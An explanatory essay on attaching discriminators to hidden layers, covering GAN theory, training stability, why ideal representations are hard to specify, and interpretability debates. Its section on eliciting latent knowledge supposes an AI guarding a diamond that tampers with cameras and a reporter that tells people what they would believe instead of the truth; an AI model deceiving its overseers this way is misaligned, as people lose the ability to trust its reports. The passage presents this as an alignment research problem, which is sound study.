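# Training hidden layers with a discriminator when the ideal representation is unknown

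## How a discriminator is attached to a hidden layer

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to distinguish reference samples, labeled "real", from samples that another network produces. Discriminators became known for training image generators, but they can also help train a network's hidden layers. In that case, the discriminator takes the activations of one hidden layer as input, and the network's training loss falls as those activations become harder to distinguish from the reference samples.

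A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The numbers they compute are called activations, and the full list of activations at one layer is the hidden representation of that input. In an image classifier, for instance, a picture might enter as 150,000 pixel values, become 512 activations near the end of the network, and leave as 1,000 class scores. The training labels specify which class score should be high, but not what the 512 activations should be.

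Latent adversarial training is a separate technique with a similar name. An adversary perturbs a network's activations to raise the network's loss, and the network learns to withstand the perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed it as a safety measure.

### Supervising a layer when the target is known

If someone could state the right activations for every input, training the layer would be ordinary regression. Write h(x) for the activations that the network computes for input x, and t(x) for the activations it ought to compute. The loss is a distance between the two, usually the squared distance:

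½ ‖h(x) − t(x)‖²

The gradient of the loss pushes each activation straight towards its own target. A picture of a dog and a picture of a cat have different targets, so the loss is high if the network swaps them.

Losses of this type are common where a target exists. For example, the perceptual loss, used to train networks that produce images, runs the produced image and the desired image through a fixed network and penalises the distance between their features. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires pairing each produced image with the particular image it should match.

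A discriminator compares the whole population of activations with a reference population, regardless of which input produced each activation. This is called distribution matching, and it is a weaker constraint than a target activation for each input.

### The combined loss and one training step

To attach a discriminator, split the network at the chosen layer. The part below is the encoder, h, which turns the input x into activations. The part above is the task head, c, which turns the activations into a prediction c(h(x)). The discriminator D is a separate network that takes in a list of activations and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the list is a reference sample. With y as the correct label, the encoder and task head minimise

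L = L_task(c(h(x)), y) + λ · L_adv(h(x))

where L_adv is the adversarial loss and λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

*Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss of this form, with a general distance between populations as the second term. It describes an adversary as "essentially a parametric distributional distance", meaning a distance whose formula is learned. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of loss, with discriminators, on the last hidden layer of a language model.

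A large weight λ on the distribution-matching term can damage the task the term is meant to help. Chevalley and colleagues ran a small synthetic test in which the encoder had to keep information about one binary variable, the label, and lose information about another. They used a fixed formula for the distance instead of a discriminator, and tried values of λ from 0 to 10. At 10, a linear classifier reading the finished representation could recover the unwanted variable only 50% of the time, which is chance, but accuracy on the label had fallen to 54.2%. One of the inputs depended on both variables, so the encoder could not discard information about one without losing some about the other.

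The training procedure comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014), which introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator to turn random noise into images. When an encoder replaces the generator, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their task labels, and a batch of reference samples of the same size.
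2. Run the inputs through the encoder and collect the activations h(x).
3. Update the discriminator. Label the reference samples 1 and the activations 0, compute the classification error, and adjust the discriminator's weights only.
4. Freeze the discriminator and run the activations through it again, this time scoring them against the label 1. The result, −log D(h(x)), is the adversarial loss.
5. Run the activations through the task head, add the task loss to λ times the adversarial loss, and update the encoder and the task head.

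In the last step, the adversarial gradient passes back through the frozen discriminator to the activations, and then into the encoder's weights. It never reaches the task head, which learns only from the task loss. The designer can discard the discriminator after training.

Step 3 may run several times for each run of the later steps. Goodfellow and colleagues ran it once each time, which requires the least computation. They advise against training the discriminator to completion each time, because this would be too slow and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset.

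### What the best discriminator computes

Let p(h) be the frequency of activation h among the reference samples and q(h) its frequency among the network's activations. The discriminator maximises the average of log D(h) over reference samples plus the average of log(1 − D(h)) over the network's samples. For any one value of h, the contribution to this total is

p(h) log D(h) + q(h) log(1 − D(h))

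Setting the derivative with respect to D(h) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and so

D*(h) = p(h) / (p(h) + q(h))

The best discriminator therefore outputs an activation's frequency in the reference population divided by the sum of its frequencies in both populations. It outputs one half when the activation is equally common in both.

Substituting D* back into the total shows what the encoder is minimising. Write m for the average of the two distributions, (p + q)/2, and KL(p ‖ m) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over p of log(p/m), which is zero only when p and m are identical. As Goodfellow and colleagues prove, the total becomes

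−log 4 + KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, half the sum of the two KL terms. It is zero when the populations match and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they do not overlap. An encoder that lowers the total against a perfect discriminator thereby lowers this divergence.

For example, suppose a hidden unit can take only three values, A, B and C. The reference samples take these values with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network produces them with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

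| Value | Reference p | Network q | Average m | D* = p/(p + q) | Loss −log D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.25 |

B contributes nothing to KL(p ‖ m), which is 0.5 log(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.35), or about 0.066 nats. KL(q ‖ m) is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is also about 0.066 nats, roughly a tenth of the maximum. Given equal numbers of samples from each side, even the best discriminator would classify only 65% of them correctly.

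In the last column, the loss is higher for C than for A, so the encoder can lower its loss by producing C less often and A more often, which is the right correction. The discriminator has to keep learning because, if it were frozen, the encoder would minimize its loss by producing A for every input. A discriminator retrained on that output would give A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, and the loss at A would rise from 0.34 to 1.10. Real activations vary continuously, so the encoder follows the slope of the discriminator's output instead of choosing among three values, but the reasoning is the same.

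Suppose training succeeds and the network's frequencies become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that ten inputs produce five As, three Bs and two Cs. There are 2,520 ways to assign those values to the ten inputs, and the discriminator gives them all the same score. Only one of them would minimize a loss with a target for each input. If it matters which assignment the network learns, the task term is the only other part of the combined loss that can determine it.

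The proof also assumes that D can be any function, that D reaches its optimum before each update, and that each update changes the distribution q directly instead of the weights of a network. These assumptions do not hold in practice, where a discriminator of limited size only approximates the divergence.

### Why the gradient can vanish

A better discriminator often gives the encoder no guidance. The simplest cause is the original loss, in which the generator minimised log(1 − D). If s is the discriminator's raw score before it is converted to the probability D, the slope of this loss with respect to s is −D. When the discriminator assigns a sample a probability of only 0.001 of being a reference sample, the slope is only 0.001 in size, so the worst samples receive the weakest correction. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that this happens early in training and recommended minimising −log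 D instead. Its slope is −(1 − D), which is 0.999 in size for the same sample.

The second cause is geometric, and changing the formula does not fix it. Suppose a unit's reference activations all lie between 2 and 3 while the network's lie between 0 and 1. A perfect discriminator outputs 1 over the first range and 0 over the second. Its output is constant within each range, so a small change in the network's activations does not affect it. If the network's activations moved up to between 0.9 and 1.9, much closer to the reference samples, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would still be log 2.

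The generator's gradient can vanish even when the two populations are close together. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this happens when both populations lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. For example, two curves drawn on a sheet of paper normally cross only at isolated points, if at all, and a sample has zero probability of landing exactly on a crossing. A perfect discriminator therefore exists however close the curves are, and its slope is zero almost everywhere on both. If the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than a constant times ε/(1 − ε), so it approaches zero as the discriminator improves.

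They tested this on an image generator by freezing it after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and training a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminators reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-pass generator, whose images already looked good. The generator's gradient shrank by orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. The experiment used images, but the same geometry is likely in a hidden layer that has many more units than the data have independent ways of varying.

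The −log D loss avoids this problem but introduces another. Where D is almost zero and almost flat, the loss's gradient is one tiny number divided by another, so small errors in the discriminator dominate the result. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that the updates have infinite variance under a simple model of those errors. They also showed that, when the discriminator is optimal, the loss pushes down KL(q ‖ p) − 2 · JSD(p, q). The first term heavily penalizes samples unlike any reference sample but barely penalizes leaving out part of the reference population. The second has the wrong sign and pushes the populations apart. A hidden layer can therefore settle into a narrow part of the reference range with little penalty.

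### Keeping the training stable

Most remedies either restrain the discriminator or make the two populations overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest creating overlap by adding random noise to both sets of samples before the discriminator receives them, and reducing the noise as training goes on. The noise spreads each population beyond the thin surface it lies on until the two overlap, which restores the slope in the discriminator's output between them.

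A recent recipe shows how people restrain a discriminator in practice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a language model to give answers that pass an automatic check and that a discriminator cannot tell from human ones. Their discriminator judges finished outputs, not hidden layers, and its verdict reaches the language model as a reward, not as a gradient. The difficulty is much the same, though, since a discriminator that gives every answer a score near zero is no use as a reward either. They take these precautions:

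- For the first 20 steps they train only the discriminator, so that the language model never learns from the scores of an untrained classifier.
- They store old samples and replay them. Half of each batch of model outputs comes from the most recent ones and half from a random selection of everything stored so far. Without old samples, a discriminator can forget a flaw it once detected, and the other network can drift back to it.
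- They update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

The warm-up guards against a discriminator that is too weak, and the accuracy limit against one that is too strong. The limit would never apply in the three-valued example above, since no discriminator could exceed 65% accuracy. It applies when the populations barely overlap, which is when the gradient is at risk.

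The discriminator's input also affects stability. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator the full text of short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone gave steadier results. They report that engineering effort reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

Another group of remedies changes the loss. An ordinary discriminator scores each sample alone. To improve stability, *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) introduced a discriminator that scores each sample relative to samples from the other class. In the paired version, the discriminator minimises −log σ(C(r) − C(h)), where C is the raw score, r is a reference sample, h is an activation, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts a score into a probability. The encoder minimises the same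 expression with r and h exchanged. The original evidence was thin, covering a few loss functions and a single random seed.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly why the comparison helps. An ordinary discriminator may separate all the reference samples from all the generated ones with a single boundary, so the generator only needs to push its samples just past the nearest part of that boundary. The generated samples can then miss whole regions of the reference population. Pairing each generated sample with a reference sample in effect keeps a boundary near every reference sample.

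They also proved that the relativistic loss does not always converge by itself. It needs gradient penalties, which are extra loss terms that increase with the steepness of the discriminator's slope. Once the two populations match, the discriminator should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away from the solution. Their test used an image dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With a penalty on reference samples only, training collapsed under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Adding a penalty on generated samples made both stable, but the ordinary loss covered only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, while the relativistic loss covered all of them. This result may not carry over to hidden layers, because an encoder's activations are also shaped by a task loss.

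### The targets a discriminator makes

*The Hidden Tasks of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Weber, 2021) showed that each generator update is equivalent to a regression step toward a target supplied by the discriminator. The argument relies only on the chain rule, so it also applies to an encoder.

Take the current activations h(x) and move them a small distance η in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss:

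h′ = h(x) − η · ∂L_adv/∂h

Training the encoder on the squared distance ½ ‖h(x) − h′‖², with h′ as a fixed target, gives a gradient of h(x) − h′ with respect to the activations. By construction, this equals η · ∂L_adv/∂h. The gradient with respect to the encoder's weights is therefore η times the adversarial gradient, so the two updates point in the same direction.

Suppose a single unit has h(x) = 1 and the discriminator's raw score is 2h − 3. The score is then −1, D is about 0.27, and the slope of −log D with respect to h is −1.46. With η = 0.1, the target is 1.146. Regressing towards this target gives a gradient of −0.146, one tenth of the adversarial gradient.

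Weber tested the equivalence by rewriting a standard image generator so that the discriminator produced explicit targets and the generator learned only by regression on them. After five passes through a dataset of faces, the generator's images were similar in quality to those from normal training.

Weber notes that the equivalence follows from gradient descent itself, and it would hold for any smooth loss, with or without a discriminator. It is still useful because it shows what kind of target the discriminator provides. The target is only a short step from the current activation, and it changes whenever the discriminator does. More importantly, it depends on the input only through h(x). If the encoder gives a dog and a cat the same activations, the discriminator gives them the same target because it never receives the picture, whereas a true target t(x) would separate them. Weber similarly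 notes that training a generator would reduce to regression on paired data if anyone knew which output belonged with which input.

Once the target is explicit, something other than a discriminator can produce it, a possibility that Weber raised. The drifting models of Deng and colleagues do this for image generation, without training a second network against the first. For each generated sample, Deng and colleagues compute a displacement that points towards nearby reference samples and away from other generated samples. They add it to the sample, freeze the result and train the generator to regress towards it. They usually apply the method to features that a fixed, pretrained network extracts from the images. Unlike the perceptual loss, they note, this does not require paired images, because the regression target is the sample's own features plus the displacement.

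The two approaches are closely related. The raw score of the optimal discriminator is log p(h) − log q(h), and its gradient points toward where reference samples are relatively more common. *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the displacement in drifting models can be interpreted as this gradient after both sets of samples have been smoothed.

Drifting models still need reference samples to drift towards, just as a discriminator needs them to learn from. Both methods need examples of what a hidden layer's contents should look like in general, though not the correct contents for each input. Photographs can serve as the examples for images, but it is much less obvious where to get examples for a hidden layer whose ideal contents nobody knows.

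## Why the ideal hidden representation is hard to specify

Specifying a target representation t(x) means stating the value every unit in the layer should have for every input. The correct outputs do not determine these values, because many different hidden representations produce the same outputs. People often cannot supply the values either. They may have a concept in mind without knowing how to express it in activations, and they disagree about what makes a representation good.

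### The same outputs allow different hidden layers

In a layer with two units, the first might hold the number of cats in a picture and the second the number of dogs. If the next layer computes 2 × cats − dogs, a picture of three cats and one dog gives the activations (3, 1) and an output of 5.

Now suppose the units hold the sum and difference of the two counts instead, so the same picture gives (4, 2). If the next layer's weights change from 2 and −1 to 0.5 and 1.5, the output is 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2, which is again 5. Both versions give the same output for every picture, since 0.5(a + b) + 1.5(a − b) = 2a − b, where a is the number of cats and b is the number of dogs.

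The same substitution works in general. Let W and b be the next layer's weights and biases, and let A be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Multiply the activations by A and replace W with WA⁻¹:

(WA⁻¹)(A h(x)) + b = W h(x) + b

For any invertible function g, the encoder can output g(h(x)) instead of h(x) if the task head first applies g⁻¹. The function g need not be linear. The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so the task loss is the same on every input, and more labelled data cannot favour either representation. A penalty on large weights might favour one, but not because its units are more meaningful.

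The architecture limits which of these changes a network can make exactly. Many layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a layer could not output −2, the difference for one cat and three dogs. It can still reorder its units or multiply any of them by a positive constant. A layer that ends without a nonlinear function can multiply its output by any invertible matrix.

Reordering the hidden units is harmless, but mixing the cat and dog counts within a unit may matter. Researchers who study identifiability look for extra assumptions that would rule out all but the harmless changes. A discriminator could also favour one version of the representation. If its reference samples were pairs of counts, it would soon learn that negative numbers come only from the network. But to choose those samples, the designer would already have to prefer counts.

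The two versions also behave differently if someone alters a unit directly. If we set the second unit to zero for the picture of three cats and one dog, the network that stores counts outputs 6, as it would for three cats and no dogs. The network that stores the sum and difference outputs 2, as it would for two cats and two dogs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in their outputs on ordinary data and still disagree under interventions.

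### Two networks that draw the same skull

The algebra shows only that different hidden layers are possible. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, showed how much the hidden layers of two real networks can differ. Each of their networks takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a single picture, which therefore records its output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations across the same pixels also form a picture, so a person can look at everything the network computes.

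One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and sometimes adding units. The site set no goal, and visitors followed whatever interested them. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetrical pictures appeared long before anything like a face.

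Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The second network's picture is effectively identical to the original.

The two networks have very different hidden units. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy has many more, and some are fine-grained textures that look nothing like a skull. The copy does not seem to represent the two sides as symmetrical in any of the 12 layers below the output.

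To find out whether this matters, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. They published selected examples, which they say show both networks favorably but are typical of most weights, and they have released the full set.

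The copy has what the paper calls a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape shared by both halves of a face, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps separate features separate.

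The algebra above leaves open the possibility that the copy's units are a mixture of perfectly orderly features, which the right matrix would reveal. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely, given how disordered the patterns are. They also redrew the activations along their directions of greatest variation, and they moved the weights in random directions. The second test does not depend on how the units are described. The copy still showed the same disorder, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

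Two other Picbreeder pictures gave similar results. One was a butterfly, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the activation patterns in its trained copy as asymmetric and unrelated to the butterfly's main structures. These networks are very small, and each draws only one picture. The comparison also changes several things at once, since Picbreeder used evolution, human choices and no fixed goal. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of evolution, with Picbreeder pictures as fixed goals and no people choosing, produced networks larger than the originals. This is weak evidence that the lack of a goal mattered more than the evolutionary algorithm.

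It is much less certain whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. They point out that the correct answers do not show whether GPT-4 has one procedure for adding or several that all work.

In most fields, nobody has a second network with the same outputs and tidier hidden units to compare with. Even the Picbreeder skull network does not supply a target representation, because there is no reason why another network should have exactly those activations. People admire it for general properties, such as symmetry and reuse.

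### When the concept exists only in people's heads

Sometimes the designer wants a layer to represent a particular human concept. People understand the concept but cannot write it as a list of activations. The network may already contain the relevant information, but in a form that nobody can read.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this difficulty as a translation problem. Suppose a language model learns from large amounts of English text and Klingon text, Klingon being the alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so it presumably contains much of what a translator would need. The problem is to find a training objective that makes it translate as well as it can.

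The usual objectives fail because nobody can grade the answers. A person who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two English translations of a Klingon sentence is better. A debate between two models does not help that person much. If one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success", the evidence consists of small hints across many passages, and understanding each passage depends on other words whose meanings may be just as uncertain. The model could also be asked to continue a text in which researchers announce what a Klingon phrase means, but this at best predicts what human researchers would conclude, which may be less than the model could work out.

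Christiano tentatively suggested training a helper model to explain Klingon to a person, and scoring it by how well the person can then predict the next Klingon word. This works only if the training favours sensible explanations over strange ones that happen to help with prediction, and Christiano knew of no credible way to ensure that.

Translating a hidden layer's activations into English poses the same problem as translating Klingon. English text is plentiful, so a discriminator could use samples of it to penalise output that does not read like English, but it would not penalise a fluent mistranslation.

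### Ontology identification

The Klingon problem assumes that most expressions have some English equivalent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider networks whose concepts might not correspond to any human ones. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

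Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers.

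Two different reporters would fit that training data. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts and answers from those. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same loss. They differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when the designers most need the truth. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

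The direct translator's job can be easy. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter only has to find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they lie inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues were more concerned with cases where no such rule is apparent. They considered several ways to get better labels:

- A human operator tampers with the camera and then labels the footage, knowing what happened.
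- AI assistants teach the operator more science, so that the operator can stage and label subtler tampering.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, and use it to produce the labels.

For each of these they describe a case in which it would fail. In the last, the best model of the world might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict footage, but they would not know how to use it to answer questions about anything else. Ontology identification is the problem of working out how such a model relates to the things people care about. (An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world treats as existing.)

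This argument is about the worst case, and real networks may be less alien. Christiano and colleagues also think the correct correspondence might be obvious to people once someone found it. They were not satisfied with that hope, because they wanted a procedure by which people would recognise the correct correspondence and did not have one.

Labels can teach a network the wrong concept even when the right one is familiar. Suppose a network learns to predict what a person will say when asked whether various objects are trees. The most useful concept for this is "what this person calls a tree", which gives better predictions than "what is a tree" because it includes any plastic tree good enough to fool the person. Defining the true concept as whatever the person would conclude after studying biology for as long as they liked might not work, because such study might never settle the matter,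 or might settle it in an unexpected way.

A target representation built from human labels would represent "what people call a tree" rather than "tree". This is good enough for many purposes, since the two concepts differ only where people are wrong. The true concept may also be easy to find in a capable network if, as some researchers expect, networks tend to converge on the same concepts. This convergence is harder to rely on when the network understands its subject much better than people do, because it may have found more useful concepts than the ones people use.

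### Criteria that conflict

A designer who cannot state a target may still ask for general qualities. Researchers often want a representation to be:

- useful, so that a simple task head performs well with it, including on new tasks;
- disentangled, with a separate unit or group of units for each factor, such as colour or size;
- sparse, with only a few units active for any one input;
- human-like, with similar activations for things that people consider similar;
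- interpretable, so that a person can say what each part does.

A layer cannot always have all of these properties. Suppose every picture shows one object in one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A disentangled layer could use ten units for the colours and ten for the shapes, with two of its 20 units active for each picture. A sparser layer could use one unit for each combination, with one of its 100 units active. The second layer has fewer active units, both in number and as a percentage, but it has ten separate units for red objects instead of a single unit for "red", much like the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe.

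Which layer is more useful depends on the task. If the training pictures include purple objects and stars but no purple stars, the disentangled layer can represent a purple star with units that have already been trained. In the sparser layer, the unit for purple stars has never been active, so the task head has learned nothing about it. But if a picture can contain two objects, the disentangled layer gives the same activations for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle, while the sparser layer gives different activations for the two pictures.

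Making a representation more human-like can also make it less useful. A layer that matches human judgement would give a real tree and a convincing plastic one almost the same activations, but a layer meant to predict which will grow has to separate them. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how closely the representations of two systems agree, where each system can be a person, a brain or a network. It lists as an open problem whether making a network's representations more like another system's would also make their behaviour more alike.

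### The 2026 dispute about single neurons

Researchers can disagree about whether a representation is interpretable, even though a person can look at a unit and try to say what it does. In late 2026, they were still arguing about whether individual units, or neurons, in language models are interpretable.

Anthropic (2023) described the usual view at the time, that neurons are not a natural unit to study because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

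Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The argument rests partly on preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

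Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on whether weak responses count. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this one job that grew by reasonable steps, but someone who looked only for a common feature in the text could call it several.

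Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about what counts as a single concept in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper. They classify neurons by their role in the network's computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate them as secondary. They also tested the accuracy of short written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

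In research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they contribute to a model's output (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron they describe is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, although the neuron looks like a mixture if judged by its inputs. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

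Even sparsity has no settled measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested in one model and raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is sparser by percentage, but someone tracing its computation would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine.

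The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt. An explanation that works only on familiar text would be of little use for anticipating unexpected behaviour, which is one of the main reasons to want explanations.

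The ideal representation may also differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping concepts in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. Many researchers look for concepts as directions, meaning fixed combinations of activations. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason for caution. He trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied.

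An interpretable neuron is not necessarily the best tool for a job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it does not give a designer a single definition of "one concept per neuron" to train for. Whether a neuron counts as representing one concept can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs, its outputs or its role in the computation. A discriminator would learn whichever definition the designer used to choose its reference samples.

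### Four degrees of ignorance

How a discriminator can help depends on what the designer knows. The easiest case is when the designer has examples of the desired format, which can serve as reference samples, but does not know which example belongs with which input. Translation from Klingon to English is one such case, because there is plenty of English text. Latent chain of thought, in which a model reasons in activations instead of words, is another if the designer wants those activations to resemble written reasoning.

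A designer with no examples may still be able to choose a distribution for the activations to follow, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve) with an average of zero. A computer can draw as many reference samples from it as training requires. But the samples have no inherent meaning, so the encoder has to learn what each region of the distribution will represent.

In other cases the designer knows only a property that the activations should have. For example, a hospital might want the representation of a medical scan not to reveal which machine took it. The designer has no outside examples of ideal activations to copy, but can compare the network's activations for scans from one machine with those for scans from another, using one set as the reference samples for the other.

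The ideal representation is hardest to specify when nobody can state any of its properties in advance and people can only react to results. A discriminator can learn from the results people prefer, but people can only judge what they can see. Picbreeder's visitors chose among finished pictures without looking at the hidden units, and the skull network still turned out to be well organised. In the diamond vault, people giving the same kind of feedback would reward footage that showed the diamond even if it was gone.

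## Comparing activations with a chosen probability distribution

The designer chooses a probability distribution for the activations to follow, called a prior, and the discriminator compares the activations with random samples from it. Several groups used this method between 2015 and 2019, mainly to learn from images without labels. Other methods then overtook it, but the idea came back in 2025 with a fixed formula instead of a discriminator and a mathematical argument for one particular prior.

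### The adversarial autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder approximates the input from the code. The reconstruction loss measures how far the result is from the original. This loss forces the code to carry information about the input, but it doesn't constrain where the codes lie. They can end up in clumps, and a code picked from a gap between clumps may decode to nonsense.

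Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, attached a discriminator to the code. Each batch of data leads to three updates:

1. **Reconstruction.** Encode the inputs, decode the codes, and adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss.
2. **Discriminator.** Adjust the discriminator to tell samples from the prior apart from the encoder's codes.
3. **Encoder.** Adjust the encoder so that its codes score more like samples from the prior.

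In the combined loss described earlier, the reconstruction loss replaces the task loss and the decoder replaces the task head.

Only the overall distribution of the codes has to match the prior. If p(x) is the distribution of the data and q(z | x) is the distribution of codes for input x, the discriminator compares the prior with

q(z) = ∫ q(z | x) p(x) dx

In Makhzani and colleagues' experiments, the encoder gives each input a single fixed code, so q(z) is the distribution of codes across the dataset.

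The variational autoencoder, an older method, also pulls codes towards a prior, but it uses a formula, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that requires the prior's exact density. A discriminator requires only samples, so the prior can be any distribution that a computer can sample from. Makhzani and colleagues used one shaped like a rolled-up sheet. They also compared the two methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, using codes of two numbers and a Gaussian prior. In their plots, the adversarial autoencoder's codes filled the space while the variational autoencoder's left several gaps, but they did not measure this difference.

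### What Gaussian and categorical priors impose

A standard Gaussian prior requires the units of the code to be independent, each with mean zero and variance one. Values near zero are the most common, and the distribution has no gaps. The decoder is therefore trained on codes from every part of the space, so a random draw from the prior should decode to a plausible image. The prior does not determine what any unit represents, and because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, it does not favour any set of axes.

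A categorical prior is much more restrictive. With ten categories, every reference sample consists of nine zeros and a single 1. If the encoder outputs 0.6 for one category and 0.4 for another, the discriminator can easily classify the output as fake, so the encoder has to output a 1 for one category and zeros for the rest. If the prior makes the categories equally common, the encoder must also assign a tenth of the inputs to each.

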